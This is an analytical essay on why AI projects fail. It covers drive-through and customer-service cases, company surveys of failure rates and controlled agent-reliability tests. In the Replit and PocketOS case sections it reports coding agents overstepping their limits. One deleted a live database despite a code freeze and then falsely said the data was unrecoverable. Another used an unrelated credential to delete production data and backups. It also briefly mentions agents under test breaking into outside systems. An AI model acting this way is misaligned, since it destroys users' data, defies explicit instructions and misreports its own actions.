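Senator compares expert systems with large language models and thinks the new boom could collapse like the old one, deflate slowly as people learn what the models are good for, or prove justified. The greatest burden in building an expert system was writing down what specialists knew. Language models avoid this by learning from text, but the knowledge they acquire is uncurated, sometimes false and very hard to inspect. Gill's findings may apply to language models better than the brittleness explanation does, because a language model can also lose its internal champion, its maintainers or its users' goodwill. A company would learn very little about the model from such a loss.

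## Reported failures of recent AI systems

Most of what the public knows about failed AI projects comes from accounts of single cases by journalists, customers and vendors. Some of these accounts are detailed enough for a reader to consider whether a better model, a different scaffold or tighter permissions would have prevented the failure. The answer often depends on how much of the surrounding software the reader counts as part of the AI system.

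### The view that many systems do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that many deployed AI products do not work. They thought critics who worried about biased or manipulative systems often made the same mistake as AI's promoters by assuming that the systems did what their makers claimed. One of their examples is the software Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud, which falsely flagged over 20,000 cases. One wrongly accused man had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

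The team started from a list of more than 800 incidents compiled with the help of journalists. It kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures into four groups:

| Kind of failure | Example | What a better model would change |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Software that claims to infer criminality from a face | Nothing, because a face does not contain the information |
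| Engineering failure | Idaho's formula for disability benefits, whose makers had to throw out two thirds of their records | Little, until somebody supplies sound records |
| Failure after deployment | A Google search that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of what not to do | Probably a lot, because the system mishandled a negation |
| Communication failure | ScaleFactor, a start-up whose "AI" accounting was mostly the work of human accountants | A good enough model could have made the claim true |

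An impossible task is a good reason to keep a product off the market, but failure at it is poor evidence about AI progress, since people and every other kind of program would fail too. Raji and colleagues also left out cases in which the harm came from the technology's surroundings, so their collection can't show how often this happens.

The paper ends by rejecting the idea that the industry will soon "inevitably" overcome its known faults. This is sound advice for a regulator, who can act against a faulty product without waiting to see if the next version is better. But it isn't evidence that the faults will last, and all 283 cases date from before ChatGPT's release.

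### Drive-through ordering at McDonald's

McDonald's automated order taker looks like the kind of failure Raji and colleagues had in mind. In October 2021 the company partnered with IBM to develop software that takes spoken orders from drivers. *McDonald's is ending its AI drive-thru test with IBM* (Nation's Restaurant News) reports that the test ran for two and a half years at about 100 restaurants. Mason Smoot, the company's chief restaurant officer in the United States, announced its end in June 2024. *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* (Morris, 2024) quotes him as saying that there had been successes but that McDonald's wanted to "explore voice ordering solutions more broadly".

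When McDonald's ended its test of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM, it declined to comment on the software's accuracy, and IBM called the technology fast and accurate, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. TechTarget's *AI deployments gone wrong*, however, reports that the system had trouble with different dialects and failed to meet accuracy levels. Verdict Foodservice describes one order for hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets and another that put bacon on ice cream.

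If the trade writers are right, the model lacked an ability that the job required. An employee with a headset hears the same accents and engine noise and usually gets the order right, so by the newcomer test the fault was mostly in the model. A better scaffold could have caught some of the mistakes. For example, sending unusually large orders to an employee would have caught the nugget order, though not the bacon one.

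It is less clear whether the limit was temporary. RetailWire reports that McDonald's said its work with IBM had given it confidence that voice ordering "will be part of our restaurants' future", although a company might say that out of politeness to a departing supplier. Verdict Foodservice considers two possibilities, that AI was overhyped and that such failures are temporary setbacks. For the second, it cites a 350-million-fold increase since 2010 in the computing power used to train AI systems. That figure describes the whole field and doesn't show that any system can take an order over traffic noise. Testing a newer model on recordings from the same restaurants would provide much better evidence.

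### Customer service at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is often cited as a firm that replaced people with AI and regretted it. According to TechSpot, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had said that chatbots handled two thirds of customer service conversations within a month of launch and did the work of 700 employees. In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people again, so that customers could always speak to a human.

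The reversal was smaller than it sounded. Klarna had kept several thousand human agents throughout, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes the new recruits as a trial group working remotely, and says Siemiatkowski hoped such workers would eventually replace the agents Klarna outsources. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that by 20 May he had clarified that the company was not backing away from AI.

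Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. Managers were partly at fault, since they chose how to judge the service, but focusing on cost would have done little harm if the cheaper chatbots had served customers as well as people did. Fortune (2025) took him to mean that chatbots are not as good as humans at some jobs.

A better model might therefore have helped, and so might a scaffold that passed difficult conversations to a person sooner. Permissions had little to do with the problem. Siemiatkowski also said that Klarna's brand depends on customers knowing they can always reach a human, a reason that would remain however much the model improved. Klarna's figures don't show how much each reason mattered, because they count the conversations chatbots handled and don't measure how many customers got their problem solved.

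### The Replit database

Replit is a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language ("vibe coding"). In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. Nine days and more than 100 hours into the work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr says that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all code changes and that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he was able to recover it.

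Lemkin blamed the tool for disobeying him, and Fortune (2025) quotes him asking how anyone could use it in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, attributed the deletion to a fault in the product's design. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he wrote that it was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and that Replit had begun separating development databases from those that hold live data. The Stack blamed Lemkin, and quoted a description of Replit's rollback function as covering database changes.

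SaaStr reviewed Replit's fixes and judged that separate test and live databases would have prevented the deletion entirely. This fix limits the agent's permissions, because the agent can no longer reach the live data by default. A new planning mode, in which the agent can discuss the code but not change it, would have let Lemkin keep asking questions during the freeze, but SaaStr doubted that it would actually enforce a freeze. SaaStr also partly accepted blame, because nobody there had imagined that the test and live versions shared a database.

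The false statement about recovery had a different cause. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which Replit has since supplied. But a new employee without the documentation could have said that she didn't know whether the data was recoverable. She would also have understood an order to change nothing, especially after being told eleven times. The agent therefore failed the newcomer test twice, even though a change to the database would have made the first mistake harmless.

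### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

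The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of a service that programmers use for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Deleting the volume erased the live database and its backups. The next morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

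Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive actions had not worked. He had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. He expected vendors to reply that he should have used a better model, and pointed out that he had paid for the best one on the market. He left the question of the model's own responsibility for a later article.

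Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the company had recovered all the data. He admits that the API deleted volumes immediately, while customers using the website had 48 hours to change their minds, and says the API now has the same delay. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, but Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed and Railway had not made the choice obvious. The narrower tokens limited which projects a program could reach, whereas Crane wanted to limit what it could do there. A token for managing the live service's domains might have needed access to the live project, so Railway's narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion.

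Abdelwahab also blames the agent. Nobody had told it to delete a database, and he thinks an agent can gradually reinterpret its task until deletion seems like a reasonable step towards fixing something else. A programmer in her first week might not have known how much the token could do either, but she would probably have asked somebody before taking it from an unrelated file and using it to delete something permanently.

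A 48-hour delay would have made the accident a minor problem. A token that worked only for domains would have prevented it, as would a model that stopped to ask. Crane's point about having the best model shows that no better one was on sale that Friday, so the failure could reflect either a temporary limit of AI models or a lasting one.

### Permissions and instructions

SaaStr and PocketOS lost their data because an agent issued a destructive command and another system accepted it. If either had not happened, the data would not have been lost. An engineer responsible for access controls can therefore call the Replit deletion a permissions fault, and Lemkin can call it a failure to follow an instruction, and both are right. They include different things in the system they are judging. The shared database is part of the product for a customer choosing a coding platform, but part of the model's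 environment for someone comparing models.

The two remedies have different implications for progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents on some platform run a million sessions a year and attempt an unauthorised deletion in one session out of every 10,000. If the platform accepts every command, customers lose 100 databases a year. New permissions that block 99% of the attempts would reduce the losses to one, and so would a new model that makes 99% fewer attempts, but only the second remedy involves a better model. With the first, agents still make 100 attempts a year, but 99 of them are blocked and don't make the news. Fewer reports of deleted databases after Replit's fix would therefore not show that agents had become better at following instructions.

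Permission limits are more reliable than instructions. Crane calls a system prompt, a vendor's standing instructions to a model, "advisory, not enforcing". Lemkin reached a similar conclusion within days of his own accident. He warned that agents cannot be trusted "by design" and that users should be certain which data an agent can access, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

But these limits also reduce what the agent can do. An agent that cannot access a live database cannot repair one overnight. If a company has to keep a person for that work, the agent is less useful than a demonstration might have suggested. The permissions explanation therefore doesn't fully defend the claim that the agent was ready for the job.

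### Failures of ability and failures of authorisation

The McDonald's system apparently could not understand some of its customers. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, was able to delete a database because it found a usable credential in a file unrelated to its task and wrote a correct command for Railway's API. A weaker agent might well have stopped at the first obstacle and left the database intact.

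The token gave the agent technical permission, so Railway's software accepted the command, but nobody at PocketOS had agreed to a deletion. Some AI developers disclosed more serious cases in 2026, in which agents under test broke into outside organisations' computer systems. These incidents show a lack of dependable conduct rather than weak ability, since breaking into a computer system takes considerable skill.

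Knowing when to stop and ask is also an ability, and these agents probably had it, if capability is defined as what a system can do at least some of the time. Coding agents often ask before taking a risky step. These agents did not do so reliably, and the consequences were severe because the action was hard to undo.

Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that fears of an autonomous agent escaping human control were "extremely premature". They argued that anyone who thinks AI is dangerous because it will work too well has to assume that it works at all. This was a reasonable response to fraud detectors that accused innocent people, but the agents of 2026 worked well enough to cause damage without being asked to.

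Counting misheard orders and unauthorised actions together would give a misleading picture of the trend. Models should mishear fewer orders as they improve. But more capable agents have more ways to exceed their instructions, and companies trust them with more valuable systems, so rapid improvement could contribute to more reports of unauthorised actions.

### What case reports leave out

In another drive-through case, a customer at Taco Bell ordered 18,000 cups of water and the voice system entered the order. The story spread widely online. TechTarget adds that, according to executives at Taco Bell's parent company, its voice systems have processed more than two million orders at 300 to 500 locations. That figure doesn't show how many orders were taken correctly. Even if 99% were, more than 20,000 were wrong, enough to produce many recordings of mistakes. The recordings therefore don't show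 whether the system makes more mistakes than a human employee.

SaaStr's later experience is much less famous than the deletion. In *We’ve Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production*, the company describes releasing three apps built with AI in 30 days, but still warns that the promise of simply describing an app and shipping it is misleading. A reader who knew only about the deletion would be too pessimistic about these tools, or too optimistic if they knew only about the three apps.

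Newsworthiness also affects which failures people hear about. A database deleted in nine seconds makes a better story than a sales tool that employees stop using after a month, although failures of the second kind may well be more common. Coverage can also make a single incident look like many. Dozens of articles about the Replit deletion draw on the same series of posts by Lemkin, so together they provide only one person's account.

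The people who explain a failure usually have something at stake. IBM was in discussions with other restaurant chains when it described its order taker as accurate. Railway wants programmers to keep connecting agents to its service, and it ends its account by recommending its own safer tools. Crane had contacted lawyers before he published. These interests don't make their accounts false. Some of the most useful statements go against the speaker's interest, such as Railway's admission that its API had no undo.

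Crane and Lemkin also published the agents' own explanations. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked". These explanations are unreliable evidence of why the agents acted, because a language model asked about its actions generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, and that answer may not match the actual cause. The Replit agent had also just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable. Logs of what an agent read and did before the deletion would be better evidence than its later explanation.

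Public databases of AI incidents can preserve mistakes from early reports. The OECD's incident monitor publishes summaries that are labelled "AI generated" and do not represent the OECD's official views. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", though Lemkin got his data back. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, though Railway later recovered the data. Its one-line explanation is that the agent misinterpreted a routine task, which leaves out the token, the missing confirmation and the backups. A researcher who counted causes from such entries would find many AI failures and few access control failures, even if poor access control had often contributed.

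## Company surveys and the failure rates they report

Company surveys can include failures that seldom make the news, because managers report on all their AI projects. The best-known result dates from the summer of 2025, when news outlets around the world reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

### Two claims with the same number

The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. Between January and June 2025, the team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

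The report uses the number for two different claims. One is that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return" on their generative AI, despite total spending of $30 billion to $40 billion. The other is that only 5% of custom tools, meaning tools that a company builds or buys for a particular task, reach production. The custom-tool figure comes from a chart showing how far organisations had got:

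| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

On these figures, 80% of the organisations never piloted a custom tool, so they had no pilot that could fail. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that 20% ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, which makes the success rate 25%. Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), the Fortune article that made the study famous, had a headline that put the failure rate of companies' generative AI pilots at 95%. Challapally and colleagues made the same mistake when they described their own chart as showing a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions".

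The claim about zero return is harder to check. BigDATAwire, a trade publication, complains that the report hardly explains how its authors calculated the 95% or what data they used. The report also moves from "zero return" to "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact", which is a different claim. A procurement executive at a drug company told the researchers that a tool might get equipment to scientists faster, but that he couldn't show his chief executive any effect on revenue or costs. His company would have no measurable return even if the tool was worth the money.

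### Sample size and the definition of success

The chart seems to come from the 52 interviews. If so, 5% is two or three organisations. For three successes out of 52, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 16%, and that assumes a random sample, which this wasn't. The success rate of pilots is even less certain. About ten of the 52 would have piloted a custom tool, and for three successes out of ten the interval is 7% to 65%.

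The definition of success also varies within the report. The summary refers to tools that "reached production". A note under the chart requires users or executives to have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and says the team measured returns six months after the pilot. Wiblin objects that such a test counts a project as a failure if it breaks even or will only become profitable next year. Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure Are Completely Wrong*, also points to the six-month window, which the report admits may be too short for complex systems. But the test was also lenient, because it accepted an executive's remark without requiring accounts.

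Another finding in the report is hard to reconcile with the 5%. Challapally and colleagues say that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. Any mixture of the two should then succeed at least 33% of the time, which is more than 25% and far more than 5%. Differing definitions might explain this, or the figures may only show who built the tools that succeeded, rather than how often each kind succeeded. The table that presents them is headed "% of Deployments" and gives 66% and 33%, which together make up nearly all deployments.

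The report's authors also had a commercial interest in its conclusions. The report concludes that companies need agents with memory, names NANDA among the frameworks that will supply them, and warns that the window for choosing a supplier is "rapidly closing". According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing or selling this kind of technology. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, calls the report clickbait and complains that readers had to get past a "cryptic form" to obtain it. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, accepts that NANDA may have had an incentive to find fault with existing tools but sees no sign that this incentive skewed the results.

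It is still believable that by mid-2025 many companies had looked at custom AI tools but few had one they considered a clear success. Those projects ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so even a sound version of the study would provide little evidence about the models companies use now.

### The learning gap

Challapally and colleagues say that model quality does not seem to explain why some companies succeed and others fail. They blame the failures on a "learning gap", meaning that most generative AI systems do not retain feedback, adapt to their context or improve over time.

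Both sides of the argument about AI progress can use this finding. Anyone who thinks the models are good enough can quote the sentence about model quality. But a tool that doesn't retain feedback lacks continual learning, which Patel thinks is what current models are missing. One buyer told the researchers that a tool was useful in its first week and then "just repeats the same mistakes", which is close to Patel's complaint about the tools he built for himself.

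The two sides disagree about what would supply the missing ability. Challapally and colleagues expect developers to supply it by building persistent memory into the software that turns a model into an agent. If that works, the model was adequate and the failures came from badly built software around it. Patel doubts that stored notes can replace practice. If he is right, companies that buy tools with memory will find that the tools still don't get much better at the job.

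The report's most informative case is a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool. She preferred to draft with ChatGPT because it gave her better results, even though the tool's vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. If that claim was true, both products used much the same model, and the tool's weakness came from the software around the model. But she would not rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it forgot her clients' preferences and did not learn from her edits.

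The survey answers do not support dismissing model quality as a cause of failure. Executives and users rated how often they met various barriers. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first, and concern about the quality of the model's output came second. The unwillingness may itself result from poor output, since people who have spent a month correcting a tool's mistakes have good reason not to want it.

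Challapally and colleagues discount the complaints about quality because many of the same people were happy with ChatGPT, but people may use ChatGPT for easier work. When asked whether they would give a task to AI or to a junior colleague, 70% chose AI for quick tasks such as emails, while 90% chose the colleague for complex projects lasting several weeks. Challapally and colleagues write that the difference between these tasks "isn't intelligence" but memory, adaptability and learning. The survey answers can't establish this, because a long project also requires planning, judgement and few mistakes over many steps, and users would prefer a colleague if AI was weak at any of these. A much better test would compare the same model with and without a good memory on the same work.

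### Abandoned projects

Two widely quoted figures from Gartner are forecasts. In July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept, a small trial of whether an idea works. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 they would cancel over 40% of projects involving AI agents, which can't be checked yet.

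In both forecasts, Gartner named causes of failure, including rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. These causes were also predictions, since the failures had not happened yet. "Unclear business value" could describe almost any failure, including a tool that gives wrong answers and an accurate tool that nobody needs.

S&P Global Market Intelligence, a financial research firm, surveyed more than 1,000 respondents and found that the share of companies that had scrapped most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% in 2024 to 42% in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The average company abandoned 46% of its proofs of concept.

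This is better evidence than a forecast, but it isn't a failure rate for AI. Companies run proofs of concept to find out cheaply which ideas to drop, and by these figures they kept slightly more than half on average. The average also weights a company that tried two ideas the same as one that tried 200.

The failure rate probably rose from 17% to 42% because many companies started projects during the excitement of 2023 and 2024 and had to decide by 2025 whether to keep paying for them. AI models improved a great deal between the two surveys, so the increase can't mean that the technology got worse, and the failure rate is a poor measure of how fast models improve.

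### Engineers' explanations

RAND, an American research organisation, studied why AI projects fail rather than how often. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* draws on interviews with data scientists and engineers in companies and universities, 65 of them according to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure*. The interviewees described five kinds of cause: leaders who misunderstand what the project is for, poor data, engineers who chase new technology for its own sake, too little investment in infrastructure, and problems that are too hard for AI.

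The contributor article *Why 84% of AI projects fail* (Vyborov, 2025) misreports this study as showing that 84% of AI implementation failures are "leadership-driven, not technical". The 84% was the share of interviewees who cited leadership as the main reason that projects fail. The two percentages can be very different. If every interviewee thought that leaders caused 51% of failures, 100% of them would name leadership as the main cause, even though almost half of the failures had a different cause.

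The interviewees were also technical staff assessing their managers' mistakes. They knew the projects well, and some of their accounts are specific enough to be convincing. *AI Apocalypse*, a blog post about the study, quotes one who said that leaders "think they have great data because they get weekly sales reports", although data collected for one purpose may be useless for another. But managers might instead have told RAND about engineers who promised too much.

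Even an accurate count of leadership failures would not separate management problems from weak models. RAND's interviewees said that salespeople and impressive demonstrations had inflated some executives' expectations. If such an executive buys a system for a job it can't do, leadership has made a mistake, but the system also lacks an ability the job requires. A survey that allows one main cause per project will record the mistake and omit the model's limitation. RAND acknowledges such limitations in its own conclusions, where it warns that in some cases "even the most advanced AI models cannot automate away a difficult task."

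### How often ordinary IT projects fail

A failure rate for AI projects is hard to interpret without a comparable rate for other technology. RAND's report says that by some estimates more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for corporate IT projects without AI. That would put the failure rate for ordinary IT projects at about 40%, but researchers have disagreed for decades about the actual rate.

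The most famous figures on software project failure come from the Standish Group, a consultancy that published its first *CHAOS* report in 1994. It classed 16% of projects as successful, meaning they finished on time and on budget with all the planned features. Another 31% were cancelled, and the remaining 53% were finished late, over budget or with features missing. The failure rate was 31% if only cancelled projects count as failures, and 84% if the last group counts too. By the stricter test, software projects in 1994 did no better than AI projects reportedly do now.

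Standish's critics doubt both its data and its definitions. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold (2006) examined its claim that project cost overruns averaged 189%. Other surveys from the period found overruns of about a third, and there were signs that Standish had asked executives specifically for stories of failure. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef (2010) applied Standish's definitions to 1,211 projects. Because the definitions compare a project with its original forecast, organisations that padded their estimates looked more successful than those that forecast honestly. AI projects can look worse than they are if managers set targets too high after watching a vendor's demonstration.

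Other researchers measure how far projects miss their targets. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier (2011) studied 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six overran its budget by 200% on average. The blog IP Carrier (2024) cites figures from the consultancy McKinsey for IT projects with budgets above $15 million. These projects delivered 56% less value than predicted on average, and about half ran over budget.

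AI projects may well fail more often than ordinary software projects, but a fair comparison would have to apply the same test to both at the same stage. S&P's 46% and Standish's 31% are not comparable, because S&P counted abandoned trials and Standish counted cancelled projects. A high failure rate is also compatible with a successful technology, since software spread through almost every office during the years when Standish was reporting that most software projects went wrong.

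### More agents and the same profits

The most recent large survey is McKinsey's, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). It drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
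|---|---|---|
| Scaling AI across the organisation | 38% | 44% |
| Scaling agents, organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | 27% | 40% |
| Scaling agents, smaller organisations | 22% | 22% |
| Any positive effect of AI on profit | 39% | 37% |

"Scaling" means an organisation has got beyond experiments and pilots. Profit is measured as EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), and the 2025 figure comes from the previous year's report by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025). A two-point difference is within the sampling error of surveys this size, so Tinkoff and colleagues reasonably call the share unchanged.

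Large companies probably wouldn't expand their use of agents this quickly if all their pilots had failed. Yet the spread of agents has not increased the share of companies that credit AI with any profit. The survey results are consistent with at least two explanations. Agents may still make so many mistakes that the cost of checking their work cancels the savings, or companies may be in the early dip of the productivity J-curve, paying now for reorganisation that will bring returns later.

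The profit question is also crude. A company where AI raised profit by 0.5% last year and 4% this year answers yes both times, so the share stays the same. Large gains would show up in the survey's count of "high performers", companies that attribute at least 5% of their EBIT to AI and describe its value as significant. They made up about 6% of respondents in both years. Returns may therefore have grown at companies that already had some, but few companies moved into the top group.

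80% of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity. People can misjudge this, and their employer may not turn the time they save into extra output or lower costs. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

The results for the high performers give some support to the slow-adoption explanation. Nearly three quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the survey's authors, concludes that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. However, there were only 92 high performers, and the cause could run the other way, since a company whose AI works well has more reason to reorganise around it. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in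 this conclusion because it sells advice on reorganisation.

The US Census Bureau covers a broader range of businesses, regularly asking a very large sample of American firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. McKinsey's figure for regular use of AI in at least one part of the business is nearly nine in ten. Most of this gap comes from differences in who is surveyed and what they are asked. Most American firms are very small, while McKinsey's respondents often work for large ones. The Bureau has since widened its question to cover any business function, which raised the reported share, so its newer figures are not comparable with the older ones.

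The Census figures measure how widely firms use AI, and only indirectly how successful it is. A firm that abandons three projects and keeps one still counts as a user. But a rising share suggests that more firms are starting to use AI than are giving it up completely.

### Harder projects at a steady failure rate

A constant failure rate can look like a lack of progress even when AI is improving. In this example with invented numbers, companies start 100 AI projects in each of two years. Some are easy, such as summarising customer complaints, and some are hard, such as settling the complaints without a human.

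| | Easy projects | Success rate | Hard projects | Success rate | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80 | 60% | 20 | 10% | 48 + 2 = 50 |
| Second year | 40 | 80% | 60 | 30% | 32 + 18 = 50 |

Half the projects fail each year, even though the systems have become better at both kinds of work, because companies have responded by attempting more of the hard kind. A survey that reported only the overall failure rate would show no improvement.

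The same totals could also come from systems that had not improved, working on the same mix of projects. To tell the difference, a survey would have to record what each project was supposed to do and which model it used, then cover the same kind of project the following year. McKinsey's published results divide AI use by department and type of tool, so a customer service department that moved from summarising complaints to settling them would appear in the same category both times.

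## Controlled tests of capability and reliability

Controlled tests avoid this weakness of company surveys because researchers can give every system the same tasks, repeat each task, and change one component at a time.

### Errors over many steps

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. It completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would complete the 100-step task about 90% of the time. Demonstrations tend to be short, so an agent can impress a buyer and then fail at most of the buyer's work, even if nothing about the buyer's office is unusual.

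This calculation assumes that steps are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. An agent that repairs half its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.5% per step instead of 1%, which raises its success rate on the 100-step task from 37% to 61%. But mistakes can cause further mistakes, as when an agent misreads a document early on and bases its later steps on the misreading.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

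METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gives agents mostly software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple link between the two in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). His model assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. If that rate is λ, the chance of getting through a task of t minutes is e^(−λt), so the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. The length of task that the agent completes with probability r is then:

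T(r) = T50 × ln r / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be only 0.0145 of it, so an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes or less.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than this model predicts. On METR's original task suite, it had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Ord's formula would then give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

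One possible reason is that the formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Suppose instead that 16% of tasks of every length need something the model lacks, and that it makes random mistakes at a constant rate on the others. To succeed 80% of the time overall, it would have to complete about 95% of the tasks within its ability, which it could do only if they were short. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, these assumptions give an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. This matches the reported figure exactly because the 16% was chosen to produce it, so the match shows only that such a mixture could explain the gap. METR also estimates both horizons from a single fitted curve, so the 80% figure depends partly on the curve's shape.

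If an agent fails a task because of a random mistake, an organisation can often rescue the task by running the agent again or checking its work. If the agent lacks an ability the task needs, it will fail every time. Testers have to run each task more than once to tell these cases apart.

### Five attempts at the same task

Rabanser and colleagues repeatedly tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated airline customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. Accuracy rose significantly without the faulty tasks, which means some apparent failures had been mistakes in the test.

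Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, with the randomness setting at zero where the developer allowed it. The team also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

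Part of this contrast comes from how the team built the score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so a third of the score had little room to rise. Predictability varied more, from 0.43 to 0.84, and the more accurate agents generally did better on it.

The robustness results are surprising if, as in the environment argument, agents fail because their surroundings are messy. Robustness to a disturbance is the agent's accuracy with the disturbance divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1. The median agent scored 1.00 when tools failed, but 0.87 when only the wording of the task changed, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". A capable newcomer would treat those requests as the same, so sensitivity to wording looks like a weakness in the model. The comparison is limited because the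 team tested only some of the faults that agents meet at work, and the language model that reworded the tasks may occasionally have changed their meaning.

Agents were also poor at recognising their own mistakes. The team measured how well an agent's confidence separated its successes from its failures, using the same kind of score that had shown the weakness of Epic's sepsis tool. Guessing scores 0.5, and the most accurate agent, which got 80% of tasks right, scored only 0.54. A company could not have relied on that agent to pick out doubtful cases for a person to review.

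Average confidence came closer to average accuracy in recent models, and the newest models broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

### What the consistency score measures

For each task, the outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. The team then averages the scores over all tasks. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The table compares this score with the chance of five successes in a row, taking p as the agent's true success rate:

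| Successes in five attempts | Consistency score | Chance of five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 100% |

An agent whose success rate rises from 20% to 80% gets no higher score, although it is about 1,000 times more likely to succeed five times in a row. An agent whose success rate rises from 0% to 60% loses almost all of its score.

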